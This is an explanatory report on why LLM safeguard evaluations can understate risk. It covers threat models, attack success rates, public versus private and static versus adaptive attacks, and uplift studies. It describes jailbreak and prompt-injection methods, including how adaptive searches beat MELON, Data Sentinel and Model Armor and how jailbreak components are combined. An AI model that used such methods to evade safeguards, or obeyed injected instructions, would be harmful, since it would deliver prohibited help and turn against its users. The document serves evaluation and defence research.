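# How Attackers' Knowledge and the Disclosure of Attacks Affect the Validity of LLM Safety Evaluations

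## What a safeguard evaluation measures

A safeguard evaluation tests how well a large language model (LLM) resists attempts to get harmful help from it. Developers, government institutes and independent companies run these tests before and after a model's release. The testers attack the model, examine its responses, and report a percentage, a number of hours, or that no attack worked. This result covers only the attacks that the testers knew and chose to try. The people the safeguards are meant to stop may know others, so the model may be less safe than the result suggests.

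### Safeguards and the ways around them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists what a well-defended commercial system might have. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers check each request and each answer. Users have to prove who they are, and the developer suspends and eventually bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. The developer also pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours using newly found attacks. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts these measures by their job: system safeguards act on someone who is already using the model, access safeguards keep that person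 out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective as attacks change.

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot for a children's treasure hunt with twenty riddles. The chatbot may give hints but never answers. Its developer has trained it to decline when a child asks for an answer outright, a filter scans each reply for the twenty answers, and the museum locks out accounts that repeatedly try to get them.

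A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. In the museum example, a child might ask for a bedtime story whose hero solves riddle seven. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, though researchers disagree about how many. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the five areas of misuse they test. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the answers to be as good as those of a model with no restrictions. "We found no universal jailbreak" is therefore a weaker claim under the stricter definition, since an attack that works four times in five would not count as universal.

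Prompt injection has a different victim. Here somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, and those instructions turn it against its own user. The museum's chatbot might read exhibitors' web pages to answer questions about opening hours, and one exhibitor might bury a line in his page that tells the chatbot to send every child to his gift stall. The child did nothing wrong and gets bad service. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the weakness to the fact that an LLM takes in data and instructions through the same channel, much like the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and keeps "direct" for instructions that the user types in.)

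The red team tries all this on the developer's behalf. Clymer and colleagues define it as a group that is paid, or given some other incentive, to show the developer safely that it can evade the safeguards. The museum's red team could be five teenagers hired for an afternoon.

### What the percentage counts

Suppose the teenagers make 100 attempts, and six succeed, giving away five of the 20 riddles. The museum can correctly report an attack success rate of either 6%, the share of attempts that succeeded, or 25%, the share of riddles given away.

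The name suggests the former, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count goals met (riddles), and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. In one comparison that they take apart, the researchers scored an older attack on a single response per request and their own on the best of 392. That difference alone can decide the outcome. If a request has a 1% chance of getting through each time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries gets through is

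$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a setting that makes the output more random, and counted a request as successful if any answer complied. The success rate was 83%, higher than an earlier study had reported for many elaborate jailbreaks on the same model.

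A rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts were allowed and how their results were combined. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) treats these choices separately from whether the evaluator scores each answer correctly.

### Tested attacks and reachable attacks

Write $T$ for the set of attacks that the testers tried and $R$ for the set of attacks that a real adversary could reach, whether by inventing them, finding them online or buying them. Let $s(a)$ be the true success of attack $a$, say the share of harmful requests on which it gets the prohibited help. If everything in $T$ is also in $R$, then

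$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in R} s(a).$$

The left side is the worst outcome that a careful tester can report, and the right side is the quantity that a safety claim is about. The inequality holds because adding attacks to a list can raise the maximum but never lower it. Any attack that the testers didn't know about or didn't get round to trying can therefore make the left side too low.

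Finding a successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If testers find an attack that works on 90% of requests, the strongest possible attack has a success rate of at least 90%, and no later test of the same system can lower that bound. If they find nothing, the measured success rate is zero, but the strongest possible attack could still have any success rate from zero to 100%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) says that the most an empirical evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

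The condition that $T$ lies inside $R$ may not hold, because testers sometimes have advantages that attackers lack. In the main test that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer does not ban red-team accounts. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get around the ban to the time they spent. Without that correction, testers could find attacks that a real user would have been banned before finding, and the safeguards would look worse than they are. Clymer and colleagues deliberately accept some error in this direction. They want a cautious estimate, so they want a red team that is more competent than the novices it represents and at least as well resourced.

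Scoring errors are the other exception. Somebody, or more often another language model, has to judge whether each answer really contains the prohibited help. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. For one try per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

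$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the formula gives the FPR, so a model that nobody can break will still show a 5% attack success rate if the judge misclassifies 5% of refusals. The error in the measured rate can also differ between models. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

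A judge that misses successful attacks lowers the measured success rate and adds to the understatement. A judge that counts failed attacks as successes can push the rate above its true value, but evaluators can correct this by reading the answers. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their attacks by hand to make sure that they had beaten the defence and not merely the scoring. Reading the answers does not correct the understatement that comes from attacks nobody tried.

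One objection is that if $R$ contains everything a determined adversary could ever find, the right side may be close to its maximum for every model, and a developer would then learn nothing from it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives some support for this, stating that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the effort required differed between systems. On one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the system to answer biological misuse requests. On another, released six months later, the same kind of result took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

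Many evaluators therefore report how much effort an attack took. This is more useful, but the inequality still applies in reverse, because the easiest attack the testers found takes at least as much effort as the easiest one that exists. Seven hours is how long that expert took on that occasion. A luckier attacker might need less time, and one who buys the finished jailbreak needs none.

### Public and private, static and adaptive

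What falls inside $R$ but outside $T$ depends a good deal on who knows about which attacks. A public attack is one that anyone can find in papers, code or online communities. A private attack is known only to its finder and anyone the finder has told. Developers read the public sources too, so public attacks are the ones they are most likely to have dealt with already. Timm and colleagues assumed that providers block the exact wording of widely circulated prompts, so in most cases they built a new version of the underlying mechanism for their tests. A test that uses only the original wording can't show whether a developer has removed the weakness a prompt exploits or only blocked that prompt.

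Attacks also differ in whether they respond to their target. A static attack is fixed before the test starts, while an adaptive attack is one that a person designs, or a program searches for, against the particular defence under test. Timm and colleagues classify a program that rewrites a prompt once, without seeing the target's reply, as static, and one that repeatedly queries the target and adjusts to its replies as dynamic. They left dynamic attacks out of the first version of their standard, and they state that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

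The two distinctions are independent. A search method can be public while the prompt it produces against a given model is new and known only to the person who ran the search. A defence that blocks every prompt in circulation may therefore fail against new prompts generated by a published method.

The museum chatbot illustrates the simplest version of the problem. A tester collects ten prompts from a forum and tries each one on all twenty riddles. The chatbot passes, with no answers revealed in 200 attempts, partly because its developer found the same forum last month and added all ten prompts to the filter. A retired teacher who spent a weekend playing with the chatbot has an eleventh prompt, which she has shown to no one. It gets the chatbot to reveal the answers to nineteen of the twenty riddles. If the tester added her prompt to the test, the same unchanged chatbot would fail badly.

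How badly the safeguard performs depends on which attempts are counted together. The success rate over all 220 attempts is 8.6%, which sounds tolerable, but nobody succeeds at that rate. Anyone who copies an attack from the forum has a 0% success rate, while the teacher and anyone she tells about her method have a 95% success rate.

### Why an average says little

An average score is suitable for most software tests but not for a safeguard evaluation, because attackers choose their inputs after seeing the defence. They try different inputs, drop those that fail and repeat those that work, so the 1% of cases that a defence gets wrong can soon make up most of what it faces. By contrast, a translation program that does well on a fair sample of sentences will probably do well on next week's, because those sentences do not depend on the program's weak spots.

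Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 published defences with stronger attacks than the original tests had used, say that overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) does more damage to these defences than elsewhere in machine learning. An overfitted model may still be partly useful on ordinary tasks, but a defence overfitted to old attacks will face new ones, because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. NIST, writing about tests of AI agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions), says that security evaluations have to keep changing because real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

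A model's general ability is also a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship ($R^2 = 0.097$).

Plenty of people who misuse a chatbot will paste in a prompt they saw online and give up when it fails. For them, the average success rate of common prompts is close to what an evaluation should measure. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got through. The average becomes misleading when a developer offers it as evidence about an attacker who won't give up.

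### Three questions for any published result

A reader can judge roughly how far $T$ fell short of $R$ from what the testers knew, how hard they tried, and what has become known since.

An attacker can know about both the defence and existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues want human red-teamers to have the details of every defence in the system. Clymer and colleagues would also let the red team search the internet for jailbreaks after release and buy them on the dark web, as long as a novice attacker could afford to do the same. A result from testers who had neither kind of knowledge may still hold for attackers who also lack both.

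Effort is the easiest of the three to underrate. NIST warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses within reach of "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". AISI's pair of tests shows how much the stopping point matters. If the expert had stopped testing the later system after an hour, AISI would have had a null result, meaning that the red team found no attack of the kind it was looking for. The expert found a universal jailbreak after six more hours.

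The result of a safeguard evaluation can become outdated as new attacks become known or the developer patches the system. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that in January 2026 the developer Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak of its newest defences after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. In February, AISI presented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that refines an attack using only the target's visible responses. CNAS ranks it as the strongest approach at that point. CNAS does not claim that the method broke the defences Anthropic had tested in January, but someone reading the January result in March had a reason to doubt it that the testers did not have when they wrote it up. Conversely, if a developer patches daily, as in the system that Clymer and colleagues imagine, a jailbreak that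 worked on the day of the test may no longer work by the time anyone reads about it.

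## Deciding what the attacker knows and can do

Testers learn different things from a week of failed attacks on a chatbot depending on whether they had its source code or only its public web page. They therefore have to write down a threat model before the first attempt, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, skill and budget. The threat model determines which attacks belong in $R$, the set within the attacker's reach. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) state theirs early in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* because, they say, disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model.

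Narisetty and colleagues' threat model concerns agents that read outside material and can send emails or move money. The attacker controls at least one thing the agent reads, such as a web page, knows the whole design including the defence, and can keep revising the attack. The attacker cannot change the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the program that enforces the rules. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that whatever the user types is trustworthy, but they note that this assumption can fail, since somebody might trick the user into pasting in a stranger's text. A test that found no successful attack under this threat model would not cover that trick.

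### What to write down

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. If the red team looked only for a universal jailbreak and found none, an attacker might still be able to get a single harmful answer, which is enough for some harms.

For access, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

| Access | What the attacker can use | What a null result supports |
|---|---|---|
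| White-box | The model's architecture and weights, its internal states, and gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output | The methods tried failed even with the model in hand. A developer needs this claim if the weights are public or somebody might steal them. |
| Black-box with output probabilities | Any input, plus the model's scores for possible outputs | The methods tried failed through an interface that returns scores. An attacker with the weights might still succeed. |
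| Text only | Any input, plus the final answer | The methods tried failed for somebody using an ordinary chat window. |

Each level includes the ones below it, since a person who holds the weights can also type. In the notation of the previous section,

$$R_{\text{text}} \subseteq R_{\text{scores}} \subseteq R_{\text{white}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \max_{a \in R_{\text{text}}} s(a) \le \max_{a \in R_{\text{scores}}} s(a) \le \max_{a \in R_{\text{white}}} s(a).$$

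A jailbreak that works through the chat window therefore counts against the system at every level. A null result carries over only from stronger attackers to weaker ones, and only if the testers also tried what the weaker attackers would try, which they often don't. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. A team that had the weights but ran only a gradient method could easily miss a jailbreak that an amateur would find by hand in an afternoon. The term "white-box" describes only the access testers had, so readers also need to know which attacks they ran.

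An attacker's knowledge of the defence can range from none to a copy of the code. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) chose an attacker near the bottom of this range, who can only send queries, does not know which defence is in place, and uses public jailbreak prompts. They argue that if a defence fails against off-the-shelf prompts, nobody can claim that it resists tailored ones. This reasoning works well when a defence fails. One filter they tested flags text with statistically odd wording, and it caught nothing in 3,000 records because the prompts were fluent English. It could not have done better against a more knowledgeable attacker. But if the filter had caught everything, the result would have applied only to attackers who copy prompts and don't know that the filter is there.

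Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt. An attacker who sees only a refusal learns little, but one who also sees a confidence score can tell whether a failed attempt came close and improve it step by step. If testers who saw only refusals found no successful attack, that result holds only as long as the deployed system reveals nothing more than refusals.

An attacker's skill consists of knowledge of the harmful subject and experience at getting chatbots to cooperate, but testers tend to treat these as one thing. A null result from novices supports a claim only about novices working alone.

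An attacker's budget covers time, money and number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures from a test of prompt injection against coding agents, in which the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If testers find no successful attack, their result doesn't apply to attackers who can make more attempts than they did. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They don't regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. A developer who only hopes to make misuse expensive needs to measure how much an attack costs.

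### Kerckhoffs's principle

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, so that a test reflects the strength of the defence and not the limitations of the attacker. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. An army can change a key in minutes, but it can't easily replace a whole system after the enemy captures a machine.

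Kerckhoffs's principle applies imperfectly to language models. A cipher's key is short and random, so a mathematician can estimate how long it would take to guess. A model trained to refuse has no key, because its tendency to refuse is spread over billions of weights, and an attacker can find a prompt that gets through without knowing any of them. The principle is therefore more useful here for testing models than for designing them, because a safety claim that depends on the attacker's ignorance will no longer hold once the attacker learns what was hidden.

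Some defences come closer to what Kerckhoffs wanted. Progent is a program outside the model that checks each action an agent wants to take against a set of rules. An attacker who has read the rules must still find a harmful action that the rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, averaging over three runs. It cut the success rate of a fixed set of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they then wrote with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point, from a weak model and a single attack template, and leave a stronger, optimised attack for later. They are right to be cautious, because when an informed attack does worse than uninformed ones, the most likely explanation is that the informed attack was weak.

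### Should secrecy count?

Developers of commercial systems can object that this standard is unrealistic because their classifiers are undisclosed. An attacker has to guess what triggers them and may be banned after a run of bad guesses. A test that tells the attacker how the classifiers work leaves out this effort. If the claim is that novices will not get past the classifiers this month, the tester has good reason to count the effort that secrecy adds, much as Clymer and colleagues add the time an attacker would lose to bans.

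The objection is weaker for claims meant to hold over time. Employees change jobs, companies publish papers about their defences, and attackers can buy a commercially available filter and practise on it privately. Attackers can also learn by querying. Google's filter Model Armor is proprietary, yet Nasr and colleagues beat it more than 90% of the time with an automated search. Their search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, so the result does not show how well it would work against a filter that did not return this information. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking works using only visible responses.

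Secrecy and bans also depend on each other, because an attacker makes up for not knowing the design by querying the system, and bans limit how much he can query. A secret classifier may hold up for a good while on a service that bans quickly, but it gives much less protection where accounts are free or where the attacker can practice on a copy that nobody monitors.

The practical approach is to test twice, once with attackers who don't know the defence and once with attackers who do, and to report both results. The difference between them is an estimate of how much protection the secrecy provides.

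### Two defences that rely on a secret

Nasr and colleagues ran this pair of tests on MELON, which protects agents from prompt injection by running them twice. In the first run, the agent does what the user asked, and MELON records every tool call, such as a request to send an email or delete a file. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with one to summarise what the tools returned. Summarising shouldn't require sending emails, so if the second run makes a tool call that also appeared in the first, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that an instruction hidden in the tools' output caused the call. The method implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing about the replacement request.

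An automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, without explicit knowledge of the defence. By chance, it had found injections that worked in the user's run and stayed inactive in the other. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it quickly found injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

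The 76% success rate without knowledge of the defence supports the claim that secrecy will not protect MELON from an attacker who can run such a search. It does not mean that three in four casual attackers would succeed, because the search refined its injections over many rounds. The 95% rate shows that MELON's design offers almost no protection on this model once an attacker has read the paper. A developer could fairly say that secrecy helped, since ignorance of the defence cut the success rate by a fifth. But that figure comes from one search method on one model, and a better search might close the gap. Rewording the secret request, the nearest thing to changing a key, would probably not restore much protection, because the informed injections only have to detect that the agent is summarising. Human red-teamers also produced 69 successful injections, which shows that people can beat MELON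 but does not give a success rate.

Data Sentinel checks text for hidden instructions by asking a separate detector model to repeat a codeword and ignore the text that follows. If the detector repeats the codeword, the text passes; otherwise, the detector has presumably followed a hidden instruction. In the original evaluation, Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train an attacker to make a model sort spam when it was supposed to judge the mood of a text, and vice versa. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

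The attack redefined the user's task in innocent-looking terms, so it did not need to discover the codeword. A secret protects only against attacks that need to discover it. The 80% is not comparable with MELON's 76%, because it measures how accurately the model did the attacker's work, not how often an attack succeeded. Unlike the MELON pair, it also does not show how much difference secrecy makes.

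### Refusals in uplift studies

Assumptions about the attacker also affect studies of how dangerous a model's help would be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that in AI safety, *uplift* means an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. A typical study gives one group a model and the internet and another group only the internet, then compares their results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit threat model. For a lone actor with little skill and few resources, uplift might mean completing a laboratory protocol with no new equipment and a poor set of reagents.

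The trouble starts when the model refuses. A participant who cannot get past the refusal gets no help, and the study records that the model was useless to him. Let $b$ be the success rate with the internet alone, $h$ the success rate when the model helps freely, and $p$ the share of participants who get past the refusals. If the others do as well as the internet group, then

$$\text{measured uplift} = p\,h + (1-p)\,b - b = p\,(h-b).$$

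If $b = 10\%$, $h = 50\%$ and $p = 0.25$, the study finds an uplift of 10 percentage points, although the model is capable of 40. The 10 points alone don't show whether the model is mildly helpful or very helpful but well guarded. If a jailbreak then becomes public, $p$ approaches 1 and the uplift rises toward 40 points, although the model hasn't changed. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), therefore asks developers to state which safety measures were active during testing. It warns that results taken only from safeguarded models can make those models look less dangerous than they would be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

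Tests of a model on its own have the same problem. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each refused more than half the samples of one task, while Claude Sonnet 4.0 refused nothing. The score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored them as zero on one virology benchmark. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) leaves refused runs out of the pass rate, and counts the model's own refusals separately from blocks by the provider. If a model refuses six tasks out of ten and solves three of the other four, it scores 30% under the first rule and 75% under the second. A user who accepts the refusals gets the 30%, but 75% is a better guess at what a jailbreaker gets, though the refused tasks may have been the harder ones.

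Zhang and colleagues also studied human participants, with the models' safeguards left on. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and 89.6% of the participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. That suggests a high $p$, but it is weak evidence because participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The participants were also novices only in biology. Some had experience in prompt engineering, and they ranged from science students to expert red-teamers, so someone new to both subjects may find the safeguards harder to get past.

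One result from the study shows how hard it is to separate the effect of refusals from other factors. The virology benchmark was the only one of eight on which access to models brought no measurable gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper. But when they ran four models on it without human users, two refused most or all of the prompts, so refusals may also have limited what participants gained.

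The most direct remedy is to run the study with the classifiers off, on a version of the model that its developer has not trained to refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model. The study then measures $h - b$, and a red team can test the safeguards separately. But outside researchers seldom have access to such a version, and it may differ from the released model in other ways. These researchers can instead ask the provider to turn off the classifiers, or choose harmless tasks that require the same skills and that the model is unlikely to refuse.

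In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models "did not have safety classifiers enabled", but they may still have refused some requests, because turning off the classifiers leaves a model's refusal training in place. The methods section lists ordinary commercial models and does not mention refusal training. The materials were harmless, though (pathogen-free human cells, a safe laboratory strain of *E. coli* and a virus that causes no disease), so refusals probably had only a small effect. The difficulties that Hong and colleagues describe are of another kind, such as models recommending the wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

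Four of the 77 participants with access to language models completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without. This null result supports a fairly narrow claim about novices who had four hours of training in using language models, no human help, and models from mid-2025. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk. The trial also does not show how well the deployed safeguards work, because the researchers had turned some of them off.

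### A threat model for the museum

The museum's treasure-hunt chatbot needs a threat model too. Its most likely attacker is a fourteen-year-old who wants the prize, a large stuffed walrus.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | One technique that reveals at least 15 of the 20 answers before the hunt closes on Sunday |
| Access | The public chat window, text only |
| Knowledge of the defence | First team: none. Second team: a full description of the filter and the chatbot's instructions, without the answers |
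| Feedback | The chatbot's reply or a standard notice that the filter has blocked it, with no scores |
| Skill | Used to chatbots, cannot program, may copy any prompt from the internet |
| Budget | Six hours and three accounts per person, with ten minutes lost for each lockout |
| Outside the test | Stealing the answer list, hiding instructions in exhibitors' web pages, automated search |

The museum hires five different teenagers for each team. If it sent the first five back in with the description, it couldn't tell whether the description or their day of practice had helped them.

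If the first team finds nothing, the museum can say that five teenagers who didn't know how the filter worked failed to find such a technique in six hours each. If the second team also finds nothing, it can say the same of teenagers who did know. Neither result applies to a more skilled attacker, such as an older sister who can program. If the second team succeeds in twenty minutes after the first has failed all day, the walrus is safe only until somebody describes the filter, and that could be the intern who built it, who leaves on Friday.

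## Testing with attacks that are already public

The easiest way to fill $T$, the set of attacks that testers try, is to collect published attacks. A tester can download a list of harmful requests and a collection of jailbreaks and measure an attack success rate within a day. Running the same test on ten models produces a ranking, but testers learn much less about how one of those models would respond to a technique that isn't in the collection.

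### What the public sets contain

Public test sets contain harmful requests, jailbreaks to apply to them, or both. AdvBench (2023) is mainly a list of about 500 harmful instructions. It was released with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of odd-looking characters to add to the end of a request. HarmBench (2024) combines a list of requests with a range of attacks. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that HarmBench covers 18 attack methods and 33 models. JailbreakBench (2024) has 100 harmful requests and an archive of prompts that jailbroke particular models.

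Researchers still test on these sets and build larger ones in the same style. Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 342 requests in 12 risk categories, 19 attack methods, 29 defences and 19 ways of scoring an answer. A researcher can change one of these and hold the rest fixed to tell whether a lower attack success rate comes from a better defence or from a scoring method that counts fewer answers as successes. A public benchmark isn't always static, since some of the 19 attacks generate new prompts in response to the target.

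What attackers want changes slowly, so a good list of requests can serve for years unless developers train on it, while a jailbreak prompt may stop working the week after somebody posts it. But testers can no longer distinguish leading models using requests alone. When Timm and colleagues sent their chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of them, including two models that later failed against dozens or hundreds of jailbreaks.

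### What they are good for

A fixed set of attacks allows a fair comparison between models, provided testers give every model the same number of tries and use the same judge. It also works as a regression test, the software practice of rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes such a test, although the prompts are OpenAI's own and not public. The share of acceptable answers to difficult prompts about gore fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, while scores in most other categories barely changed. OpenAI chose prompts that its earlier models had handled badly, so the 70.8% doesn't indicate how often the model answers acceptably in ordinary use. Developers can still use the drop to decide what to investigate, without needing a new attack.

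Public attacks can also serve as a minimum test. If a prompt from a forum gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator doesn't need to test further, because anyone who can use a search engine can find and use the same prompt. A model that resists every prompt on the forum has met only this minimum standard.

### Why a near-zero rate may not carry over

A developer can lower the success rate on a public set of attacks without making the model much safer. If the requests in the set end up in the training data, the model may learn to refuse them but still answer similar requests that are worded differently. If a filter blocks the exact text of known jailbreaks, rewording them may be enough to get past it. Outside testers usually can't tell how much either of these lowered the rate, because developers seldom publish their training data or filters.

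A developer may also build a defence around a peculiarity of the known attacks. GCG's strings of odd characters tend to stop working when a few characters change. A defence called SmoothLLM exploits this by making several copies of each prompt, changing some characters at random in each, and going by the majority of the resulting answers. In SmoothLLM's original evaluation, changing 10% of the characters reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. Erase-and-Check, another defence, deletes words from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. It comes with a proof that if an attacker adds a string of limited length to a harmful request, the defence will catch the request at least as often as the filter catches the request alone.

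Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check on 100 public jailbreak prompts from more than 40 sources. These prompts were fluent English, such as role-play and invented scenarios, without an odd string at the end. SmoothLLM's random changes raised the attack success rate. With Erase-and-Check, the rate was the same however many words it deleted, because the harmful meaning was spread through the whole prompt. The proof about Erase-and-Check is still correct, but it applies only to a kind of attack that these prompts don't use. A third defence, a monitor that checks a whole conversation for growing signs of harm, did not flag 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

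The defences did well against one kind of public attack but failed against another, so a developer could have found the problem quickly by downloading the second kind and testing with it.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues designed their leaderboard with some of these problems in mind. Most of them work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests unreleased models for developers. In July 2026 they published results for four companies' leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

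They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components. They took most of these from papers, code and online communities, usually rewording them to get around blocks on exact prompts, and devised a few themselves.

| Component | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds pressure or context, such as a persona or a claim of authority |
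| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed further message after the model's first answer |

A complete attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation, and an optional follow-up. That allows more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of them at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced red-teamer then assembled another 500, with the same even spread, from components that tend to work in practice, without tailoring the attacks to any particular model.

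The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half ask for technical details with little innocent use, without stating an aim, and outside specialists reviewed this second half. A jailbreak that only disguises bad intentions may therefore do well on the first half and badly on the second.

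Running every combination on every request and every model would have taken more than two million conversations, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. The attack has to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then has to work on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it has to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests, or 54 of them.

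An attack that passes the third stage in at least one domain counts as a universal jailbreak for that model.

The low bar in the first stage keeps good attacks from dropping out by bad luck. If an attack works on 75% of requests and the requests are independent, the chance that it passes is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{8}\binom{8}{k}(0.75)^k(0.25)^{8-k}\approx 0.97.$$

An attack that works on only 25% of requests passes the first stage about 11% of the time, but it has under a 1% chance of also passing the second stage, which uses fresh requests. The screening therefore saves a great deal of money and rejects few attacks that would have qualified.

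| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-made combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The counts are probably too low, since the automated judges missed about a quarter of the real successes. However, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Most of the "universal" attacks found by the random search worked in only one domain, and the search found none in biology on any of the four models.

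The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones, by a factor of about 12 on Grok 4.5 and 26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both groups came from the same 67 components, so the difference lies in knowing which components go together. Two teams could test the same model with the same public techniques and report very different levels of safety because one had a better red-teamer. But the expert did not find new kinds of weakness. Across the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of the expert and random attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use a low-effort random search to find which domains are weak, although it badly understates how weak they are.

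The leaderboard also works as a regression test. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. An average over the five domains could have hidden both changes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks.

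A security leaderboard run by F5, a company that sells security products, matches FAR.AI's ranking at the top and bottom. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (F5, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 entered the leaderboard at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. This agreement makes it less likely that FAR.AI's order is due only to the attacks it chose. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* placed the newer Grok 4.7 third, so an older model's rank can be a poor guide to the security of a company's newer models.

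### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues also used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. To meet it, a developer needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent people from reliably getting usable help in the five domains with any known or easily found version of these jailbreaks. They consider this fair because more than one developer has already met the standard with publicly described defences, such as independent filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

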